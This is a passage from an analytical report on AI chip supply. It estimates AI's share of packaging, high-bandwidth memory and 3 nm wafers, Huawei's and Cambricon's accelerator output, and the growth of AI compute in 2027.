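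The treatment of part-finished stock adds a little more to the share. The 12% calculation assumes that half of these units had reached packaging, rather than 70%. Dies that haven't been packaged have no memory and cost less, so the same inventory balance covers more units. In the Nvidia example, this raises the number of units from 1.24 million to 1.63 million, which would take about 20,000 more wafers and bring the share close to 12%. The match is partly luck, because the calculations differ in other ways.

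The 11% figure, which Epoch AI gave in May 2026 for 2024 and 2025 together, is harder to explain, because combining the methodology's two annual figures gives about 9%. The 11% may come from an earlier version of the model. The evidence doesn't support a more precise figure for 2025 than about a tenth.

### What a high share means

When AI companies already use most of an input's supply, they have few other customers to displace. In the first quarter of 2025, taking every CoWoS wafer that the four companies weren't already using would have given them about 1% more. Taking all the remaining HBM in the fourth quarter would have given them 3% more. But if they had outbid phone makers and others for 5% of the logic wafers those customers used in 2025, they would have had about 172,000 more wafers, an increase of 45%.

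Epoch AI thinks advanced fabs were still heavily used. It calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI companies could buy a larger share of their capacity without waiting for new factories.

A high share does not always mean that factories were full, either. The supply figure for CoWoS is an estimate of capacity, so 99% means there was almost no slack. The figure for HBM is the value of what suppliers sold. HBM has few uses outside accelerators, so its main buyers would account for nearly all sales even if memory makers had idle lines. Showing a shortage of HBM therefore requires other evidence, which was strong in this case. Suppliers had sold all they could make, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

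Totals can also hide a shortage. According to industry reports cited by Epoch AI, unused stock of the older CoWoS-S was building up in mid-2025, while the CoWoS-L that Blackwell needs remained in short supply. A forecaster looking only at the 83% figure for all CoWoS might have concluded that Nvidia could package many more Blackwells, even though the spare capacity was largely CoWoS-S.

### The unexplained remainder

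Epoch AI's data lists whatever the four companies didn't use as "Other". This is the difference between two estimates, so it includes purchases by other chip designers, idle capacity, parts suppliers were holding, and error. In 2025 it was about 13% of CoWoS, or roughly 84,000 wafers. If JP Morgan is right about Broadcom, 15,000 of those wafers went into chips that Broadcom helped design.

A large remainder can still be informative. It reached 36% of HBM, about $2.65 billion, in late 2024 as Chinese companies stockpiled before export controls took effect, then fell to 15% the next quarter.

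A forecaster can learn much less from a small remainder. The 3% left in the last quarter of 2025 was worth about $340 million, and it would more than double if Nvidia's part-finished chips held 10% less memory than estimated above. Annual figures are more reliable. Epoch AI puts the chance that the four companies' estimated use exceeds total supply in 2025 at about 5% for HBM and close to zero for CoWoS.

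### Why memory makers can't simply switch lines

Few buyers outside AI use HBM, so AI chipmakers can't get much more of it by displacing other buyers. But memory makers build HBM from DRAM, which phones and PCs also use, and could in principle switch more of their DRAM lines to HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate, however, that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4, the generation in Nvidia's Rubin, could need nearly four times as much.

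HBM's lower density explains part of this, because its vertical channels take up area. By the SK Hynix figures given earlier, ordinary memory stores 1.85 times as much per square millimetre as HBM3.

Failed stacks probably explain much of the rest. One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers had a 97% chance (an invented figure) of working once in place, only 69% of stacks would work. Dividing 1.85 by 0.69 gives 2.7, which is already close to three. HBM4 has a wider connection to the logic die and so needs more channels. Customers also want it to run faster, which fewer dies can do.

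The ratio greatly reduces how much a slump in phone and PC sales could add to HBM supply. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. Making HBM on the same wafers would meet only 20–27% of that demand, and memory makers would still have to stack and test it. They also had less reason to switch in 2026, when ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM.

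### AI's share of 3 nm wafers in 2026

According to Epoch AI, Apple alone probably used more wafers from TSMC's N3 family in 2025 than all four AI designers combined. That changed when the main accelerators, including Rubin, Trainium3 and Google's newer TPUs, moved to 3 nm together. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺* cites TrendForce's analysts as saying that most high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved to 2 nm, so they needed the same wafers as the accelerators at the same time.

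In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would use just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity. They also thought the constraint on CoWoS packaging was easing, partly because TSMC had little reason to add packaging capacity for wafers it couldn't make.

The 60% and Epoch AI's tenth measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that AI's share rose sixfold. Epoch AI counts only the accelerators of four US designers, as a share of all 3 nm and 5 nm-class wafers in the world. The 60% also includes the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers, and it is a share of N3 alone. The invented figures below show how far apart the two measures can be in the same year.

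| | N3 wafers | N5 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| All products | 2.0 million | 2.4 million |
| Accelerators | 0.7 million | 0.4 million |
| Other chips for AI servers | 0.5 million | 0 |

Here AI takes 60% of N3 (1.2 million of 2 million), but accelerators take 25% of the combined total (1.1 million of 4.4 million). High-performance computing brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That figure is easy to mistake for AI's share, but Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* notes that the category is broader than AI.

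If the 2027 forecast is right, logic will become much more like HBM. Raising AI's share of N3 wafers from 60% to 86% would give AI 43% more of them even if TSMC's output didn't grow. Displacing every remaining customer after that would add only another 16%, so AI companies could then get many more N3 wafers only if TSMC made more.

### Which input is scarcest in late 2026

Epoch AI's component estimates stop at the end of 2025, so the evidence for late 2026 comes from what suppliers and customers say and do. Because suppliers gain when buyers believe their product is scarce, their statements deserve less weight than actions that cost money.

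**Logic.** TSMC's chief executive said on 15 October that the gap between AI supply and demand was still large, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026). TSMC's expansion supports this. The company normally stops expanding a node once it reaches its target, but it is now building more N3 fabs and converting N5 tools to N3, according to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). It had earlier refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips, according to a report in The Information cited in Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*.

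**Memory.** SK Hynix told analysts in late October that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Some of that demand may be inflated, since buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. The company called its DRAM and HBM "effectively sold out" through 2029, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that this includes amounts still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK Hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030.

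Micron is in a similar position. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that its customers have committed $32 billion under long-term agreements, mostly in cash deposits. Most of Micron's HBM for 2027 is already under contract at much higher prices, and the company expects its 2027 and 2028 financial years to be much tighter than 2026. It is spending more on construction, but *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that most of the increase is meant to provide cleanroom space from late 2028.

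The best evidence that memory is the limit comes from changes to the accelerators. In August, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reported that Nvidia was testing versions of its next chip with much less memory. By late October, Samsung and SK Hynix were preparing to make HBM4 stacks for Nvidia with eight layers instead of 12, according to *일단 물량부터 달라"…HBM 품귀에 엔비디아도 눈높이 낮췄다* (이). With eight layers, the same number of DRAM dies fills 1.5 times as many stacks, but each stack holds a third less memory, and the price per gigabyte is likely to be 10–20% higher. SK Hynix confirmed, without naming Nvidia, that some customers were switching to stacks with fewer layers to build more accelerators from a limited supply.

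A company would accept those terms only if memory were limiting its production and it expected to have enough logic and packaging for the extra chips. If each accelerator kept the same number of stacks, using the same number of DRAM dies would take 50% more logic and packaging.

How far Nvidia will go is uncertain. DigiTimes expects most Rubin products to keep 12 layers, according to *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить?* (2026). This is compatible with the Korean report about Rubin Ultra, which could be an exception.

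Nvidia has also lowered Rubin's published memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), which cites the technology site IT Home. With eight memory stacks, each connection would need to run at about 9.4 gigabits a second instead of 10.7. Chiam and colleagues had reported in March that memory makers were struggling to reach 11 gigabits a second with acceptable yields. More of their output would meet the lower target, but Nvidia hasn't explained the change.

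**Packaging.** The CoWoS shortage seems less likely to be easing than it did in March. TSMC may raise its CoWoS prices by 10–20%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026), which cites a Taiwanese newspaper and attributes the strain partly to new demand from server processors. Tom's Hardware reports that some packaging and testing tools take up to eight months to arrive. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Testing can therefore delay accelerators even when CoWoS lines have spare capacity, and a count of CoWoS wafers wouldn't show that delay.

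Still, packaging capacity is growing fast. Reported targets imply growth of 50% to 115% in 2027, depending on the source. TSMC promised in October to provide enough CoWoS for its customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Its chief executive also hinted that TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel's rival process but couldn't get enough of it, as Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports. This suggests that TSMC expects to have some packaging capacity to spare, though he made no promise.

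The limiting input may also depend on the buyer. According to TrendForce's April analysis, Nvidia reserved 3 nm wafers, CoWoS, HBM and circuit-board materials early, while Google and others were left with plenty of some parts and too few of others. Shortages of smaller components can also delay finished systems. A Broadcom product director quoted in *Broadcom sounds the alarm* (Jacobs, 2026) called TSMC's capacity the bottleneck for 2026 but said lasers and circuit boards were also in short supply.

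High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most likely limit on Nvidia's accelerator production in 2027, and 3 nm logic is a close second. The order is less certain for the whole industry, because a company with too few 3 nm wafers gains nothing from more HBM. A forecast for 2027 should therefore calculate how many accelerators the HBM supply allows twice, once with 12-layer stacks and once with 8-layer stacks. If the 8-layer figure exceeds the number that the available logic or packaging can support, then output is limited by whichever of those two supports fewer accelerators.

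## Estimating production in China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, doesn't report how many Ascend accelerators it sells, and it has reasons not to, since many contain parts that US export controls barred it from buying. Without revenue or prices to work from, forecasters start from the inputs (wafers, yields and memory) and compare the result with teardowns, trade data and officials' statements. This approach gives about 800,000 Ascends for 2025 and about 1.5 million for 2026. The 2026 figure is much less certain, mainly because of memory.

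### How many chips SMIC could supply

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Ascend dies on 7 nm-class lines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calls this conservative. *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (Reuters, 2026) gives a much lower figure for the whole country, fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 a month within one to two years. That target is five times Nikkei's starting figure, but *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* (Tom's Hardware) points out that it is only double the 50,000 a month SemiAnalysis had estimated for SMIC.

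Nikkei described output and SemiAnalysis described capacity, so idle or failing lines could explain part of the gap. SMIC's disclosures don't show whether they do. SMIC reported 93.7% utilisation in August, according to TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026), but that figure covers all its fabs, including those that make older chips.

Other fabs could add to the total. TrendForce (2025) relays a Financial Times report that three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would open by the end of 2026 and could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and runs them. SMIC's rival Hua Hong may reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. New fabs contribute little in their first year, so the calculation below leaves them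 out.

The share of SMIC's wafers that goes to Ascend is even harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues thought that a single-digit percentage would be enough for more than a million dies and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. In 2025 SMIC still gave most of its advanced capacity to phone processors, whose small dies yield better. Ascend's share may have grown since. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first.

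The SemiAnalysis article mistakenly says that 20,000 wafers a month would yield "millions of Ascend die per month". Each die in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, measures about 665 mm², so about 77 fit on a wafer. Even if every die worked, 20,000 wafers would yield only about 1.5 million a month. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives a much more plausible figure of several million chips a year.

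Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI. A wafer holds about 137 of them. Estimates of their yield have to rely on two rough figures:

- Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that 70% of the dies for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip work. Under the simple yield model, the same defect density gives 35% for a 950 die.
- Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an estimate of 26% for SMIC's 7 nm yield from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, but gives no die size. If the figure describes a 910C die, a 950 die would yield about 44%.

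For packaging, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of attempts succeed, compared with 95–99% for TSMC's simpler CoWoS process.

The middle case below uses SMIC's average capacity in 2026, assuming steady growth from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, and an assumed 20% share for Ascend. The result is:

**52,500 × 12 × 20% × 137 × 35% ÷ 2 × 80% = 2.4 million chips**

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Chips in 2026 if only this input changes |
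|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 20,000 | 52,500 | 60,000 | 0.9–2.8 million |
| Share for Ascend | 5% | 20% | 38% | 0.6–4.6 million |
| Die yield | 26% | 35% | 44% | 1.8–3.0 million |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 80% | 95% | 2.4–2.9 million |

The share for Ascend affects the estimate most, because the high value gives almost eight times as many chips as the low one. SMIC and the government can change this share quickly if Huawei has enough memory to use the dies.

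### How much memory Huawei has

Before US controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect, Chinese companies bought as much of it as they could. Patel and colleagues estimate that these companies acquired 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in December 2024, between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline.

This account fits the 36% of world HBM supply, worth $2.65 billion, that Epoch AI couldn't trace to the four large US chip designers in the fourth quarter of 2024. At 16 GB a stack and $12–15 per GB, Samsung's December shipments would make up $1.3–1.7 billion of that. All 13 million stacks would be worth $2.5–3.1 billion, so they could make up all of the untraced supply if nearly all of them arrived that quarter. The untraced share fell to 15% in the next quarter, as expected if the controls cut off most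 Chinese buyers, but these figures don't show who bought the untraced HBM.

Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026 by subtracting what its earlier chips used.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208 million GB |
| Huawei's assumed share (80%) | 166 million GB |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including failed packages | 122 million GB |
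| Left for 2026 | 45 million GB |
| Divide by 160 GB per working 910C | 280,000 chips |

The 910C carries 128 GB of memory, and the 80% packaging yield raises the amount needed to 160 GB per working chip. The estimate is very sensitive to the initial assumptions because it is what remains after a large subtraction. Huawei had enough memory left for 150,000 chips if it got 70% of the stockpile, and enough for 410,000 if it got 90%.

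Epoch AI then adds the other sources of memory. It rates an Ascend 950 at about 0.5 H100-equivalents and a 910C at about 0.8, and the H100-equivalents in the table are calculated from these ratings.

| Memory | Chip | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
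| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** |

Half the chips, the 950PRs, don't use HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads its input, which needs less memory bandwidth. The chip probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones, and its bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. A forecast based only on HBM would miss half of Huawei's units and over 40% of its computing power. But the 950PR figure of 750,000 comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and Huawei hasn't published how many it has made. If it made half as many, the year's total would fall to about 1.1 million chips.

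The estimate of smuggled memory is the most speculative part. Epoch AI treated any monthly revenue above the normal level at two Samsung distributors as sales of restricted HBM, then divided it by a price of $15 per GB. The smuggled HBM from both years accounts for about 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips.

Chinese HBM production has begun but is still small. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest memory maker, has started small-scale production of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to a Korean report that Heffernan cites. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI adds a tenth as much for XMC, a smaller company, and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's.

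Timing affects the estimate more than any of those shares. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the rate of 30,000 only in December, and that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate of how many 950DTs Chinese HBM could support in 2026 from nearly a million to 240,000.

An earlier forecast gives some support for the lower number. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At 128 GB each, 250,000 910Cs would hold 32 million GB. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs, with 96 GB each, would need about 29 million GB, including packaging losses. Both forecasts rely on SemiAnalysis' view of CXMT, so they are not independent.

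A forecaster who knows the chip mix can check whether SMIC could supply the dies. At the middle case's yields, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 4,700 wafers a month, or 9% of SemiAnalysis' estimate of SMIC's capacity. The 430,000 910Cs have much larger dies and would need another 6,600 wafers a month if SMIC made all of them. The total of about 11,200 is 21% of SemiAnalysis' estimate but 56% of Nikkei's. Logic dies would therefore limit Huawei's production only if Nikkei's estimate is right and phone processors keep most of the wafers, and memory is the more likely limit.

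### Why the published totals differ

US officials have given both the lowest and the highest figures. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year. Six months later, the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to the House Select Committee on China, Bloomberg reported that the decision took account of estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The committee disputed those estimates. Both figures came up in arguments over export controls, where a low figure suggests that the controls work and a high figure suggests that they no longer matter.

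*China’s AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations) uses a middle and a high scenario. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives a rough total for 2026.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | 200,000 or fewer | "A few million" | Capacity; for 2026, only 910Cs |
| McGuire | 400,000–800,000 | 1–2 million | Middle and high scenarios |
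| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | Finished chips; for 2026, only those with Chinese HBM |
| ChinaTalk | | About 1 million | Mainly Ascends |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Finished chips with memory from any source |

Patel and colleagues forecast a fall in 2026 because they assumed no smuggling, expected the foreign stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM alone is about the same as theirs, and the other 1.26 million chips in its total come from the sources they excluded.

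Some figures count dies and others count packages. The older 910B has one die, while the 910C and both versions of the 950 have two. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. A later Wall Street Journal report, cited by Epoch AI, said Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. If those are all two-die chips, they contain 3 million dies, nearly twice the earlier plan.

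Others count production at different stages. For 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, well above the 805,000 chips that Huawei could finish with the available memory.

Analysts can also cite a forecast for the wrong year. McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that range is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. He describes his high scenario of 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

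Dies from TSMC cause the largest disagreement about what China itself can make. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through a shell company before the US closed that route. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that these are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The research firm TechInsights later took a 910C apart and found TSMC dies alongside memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

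These dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei finished in 2024 and 2025. By SemiAnalysis' figures, the chips from those two years contain about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million including those lost in failed packages. Sales totals are therefore no evidence that SMIC made any of the dies. McGuire suspects it made few or none, while Patel and colleagues believe it made a great many. Kessler's figure of 200,000 was for "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Epoch AI suggests the figure might cover only chips made entirely in China, which could make it compatible with a total of 800,000, but Kessler's wording doesn't include that restriction.

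The dispute should become easier to settle. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about mid-2026, so continued high output after that would have to come mostly from Chinese fabs. A teardown of an Ascend 950 would show who made its dies and memory.

Estimates of computing power differ as well. In testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. At 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's 880,000. The number format used to compare chips could explain some of the gap. Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s equal about 216,000 B300s by 8-bit speed but 158,000 by 4-bit speed.

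Agreement between sources can also be misleading when one takes its figures from another. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have made about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of that, and ChinaTalk took its Huawei figures from Epoch AI. The rest comes from smaller designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head with 470,000 chips that average only 0.15 H100-equivalents each.

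### Cambricon's disclosed numbers

Production is much easier to estimate when a company publishes unit counts. In its 2025 annual report, Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, reported making 127,673 chips and selling 117,436. The only complication is that these totals include small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres.

Epoch AI uses 2024 figures to separate the two kinds. The report's growth rates imply that Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 38,900. Other analysts put 2024 shipments of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, at 25,000 to 26,000, so Epoch AI treats the remaining 13,900 as small chips. Those brought in 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan each. In 2025, small-chip revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan, or about 7,200 chips at the same price. Subtracting these from the 2025 total leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

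The first step is the weak one, because the production figure for 2024 should also include small chips, but this has little effect on the result. If Cambricon sold no small chips in 2025, the count would rise to 117,000, and if small chips cost half as much as Epoch AI assumes, it would fall to 103,000, both within 7% of the estimate. By comparison, published figures for Huawei in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

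The chip's performance is now the larger uncertainty. It is equivalent to 0.26 H100s based on its reported 8-bit speed, or 0.35 based on a reported 16-bit speed. At the lower rating, Cambricon's 2025 sales equal about 29,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a twentieth of Huawei's. The company's share could grow, since Bloomberg reports a target of 500,000 chips for 2026. Those chips would compete with Ascends for SMIC's wafers and Chinese HBM.

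### What satellite images show

Satellite images have shown new fabs being built for SMIC and for companies linked to Huawei, including a group of plants in Shenzhen that the Financial Times examined in 2025. As in Arizona, the images can show when the buildings went up but not which machines are inside, so they can't show whether a line makes 7 nm or 28 nm chips. They also don't identify the owner, which matters because Huawei works through a network of shell companies.

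Equipment purchases are better evidence that the fabs are filling up with machines. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But some of those machines went to engineers trying to copy them, so the spending is an imprecise guide to wafer output.

Data centres are easier to assess from above than fabs, because much of their cooling equipment stands outdoors. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units, estimated how much heat they could remove, and inferred the electrical power from that. It found four buildings with dense cooling, three of them operating, with a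 combined capacity of 286 megawatts. The site's substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, so the estimate is about the right size.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power available for computing equipment and a total computing capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger holds about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, which works out to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the equipment around it. If each chip needed 2 kilowatts, the same power would run 85,000 chips.

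Horinger can't be used to confirm the estimate of Huawei's production, because Epoch AI inferred the mix of chips there partly from its own figures for Huawei's sales. The images show that the site could power about that many Ascends, but not that Huawei has installed them. Even if they are all installed, they would be only about 16% of the 650,000 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei sold through 2025.

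A more direct check comes from Huawei, which said in September 2026 that it had put more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs into operation, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. If each has 384 chips, like Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. That fits easily within Epoch AI's totals. If Huawei had made only 200,000 Ascends a year since the start of 2025, it would have made about 350,000 by then, fewer than these systems hold.

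## Forecasting AI compute from planned capacity

Current plans for wafers and packaging suggest that the computing power of AI chips sold will grow roughly 1.8 to 2.5 times in 2027. The recent trend, about 2.5 times a year, is at the top of that range. Growth at 3 nm will probably slow in 2028 because by then AI companies will have taken nearly all the wafers that phone and PC makers used to buy.

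### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in volume. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate was higher, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A repost, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives the 90% interval for that estimate as 2.7 to 4.1.

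The January figure looks like growth in the stock of chips, because Epoch AI described it as growth in "total available computing capacity". But according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, the trend line was fitted to quarterly sales. Both figures therefore describe the flow of new chips, and the difference comes mostly from the period. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5-fold averages:

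**(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) = 3.3-fold a year**

In Epoch AI's January data, the 2023 surge appears as a 5.9-fold rise in the quarterly total, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The total rises another 73% in the next quarter, but the table has no rows for AMD, Huawei or Amazon before then. The combined total for Nvidia and Google alone rises 30%. A trend line that spans the start of 2024 would count the three companies' entry into the dataset as growth unless the analyst corrected for it.

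The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while sales of new compute grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In the year to mid-2026, the stock grew 2.6-fold. The stock's growth rate was falling towards that of sales, so this slowdown doesn't mean that factories were making less.

Even a two-year forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. A stock that tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025 must have gained about 13 million that year. If annual sales grow 2.5-fold each year, the stock reaches 136 million by the end of 2027. If they grow 3.3-fold, it reaches 209 million, about 50% more.

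The lower rate is the better starting point because it excludes the 2023 surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the evidence for this was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

### Splitting growth into parts

The wafers-to-compute identity also works for growth rates:

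**growth in AI compute = growth in wafers × growth in AI's share × growth in computing power per wafer**

In 2025, for example, sales of AI compute grew 2.7-fold. Four US designers' share of advanced logic wafers rose from about 7% to 10%, a factor of 1.4, so the other two terms together must have contributed a factor of about 1.9. Some of that was a one-time gain from export controls that stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weakened version of the H100 that Epoch AI rates at only 0.15 H100s. The end of those sales raised the average computing power per wafer without any improvement in the other chips.

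Forecasters can use the same split to project growth at a single node. Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm (N3) wafers to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. The other two factors in the table are illustrative.

| Factor | 2026 to 2027 | 2027 to 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AI's share | 86% ÷ 60% = 1.43 | At most 100% ÷ 86% = 1.16 |
| Computing power per wafer | 1.3 | 1.3 |
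| **Growth in AI compute from N3** | **2.2-fold** | **At most 1.8-fold** |

Once AI has every wafer, only the first and last factors remain, and growth falls to 1.6-fold a year.

The factor of 1.2 for wafers fits reports of TSMC's capacity. If N3 capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to 180,000 at the end, it averages 155,000 for the year. If it then stayed at 180,000 throughout 2027, output would rise by 16%, and new fabs that open during the year could add a few per cent more.

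*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses a historical trend of 1.35-fold growth a year in computing power per wafer. That rate would raise the 2027 result to 2.3-fold. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.25- to 1.47-fold a year for a related trend, performance per dollar. The top of that range would raise the result to 2.5-fold.

Growth at one node overstates growth in total AI compute when chip production is moving there from another node. Suppose accelerators use 700,000 N3 wafers and 400,000 N5 wafers in 2026 (invented figures), and an N3 wafer provides twice as much computing power. Dean expected about that ratio between Nvidia's Rubin and Blackwell generations. If N3 compute grows 2.2-fold in 2027 while N5 compute halves, because TSMC converts the tools or Nvidia stops ordering Blackwells, total AI compute grows only about 1.8-fold.

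The move to 2 nm (N2) has the opposite effect. AMD already uses N2 for its MI400 compute dies, and TSMC expects annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026). AI companies can outbid phone makers for those wafers too, so the table's limit of 1.16 applies to N3, not to AI compute as a whole.

Two measurement details can also distort the forecast. AI's share of N3 includes server processors and network chips, and if they take a growing part of it, accelerator output will grow more slowly than AI's total use of N3. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit ratings midway through a series would make compute appear to grow even if wafer output stayed the same.

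Packaging capacity gives a separate estimate. CoWoS capacity roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, using the year-end midpoints, while AI compute grew 2.7-fold, so computing power per CoWoS wafer must have risen about 1.35-fold. Reported targets for 2027 imply capacity growth of 50% to 115%. If computing power per wafer rises by the same factor again, AI compute would grow 2.0-fold to 2.9-fold, so packaging probably won't hold growth below what N3 allows.

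A reasonable range for 2027 is therefore 1.8-fold to 2.5-fold. The low end assumes that N5 output falls as N3 output rises, and the high end assumes large gains per wafer. The result could fall below this range because the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most likely limit on Nvidia's production that year.

### What sets the pace of new capacity

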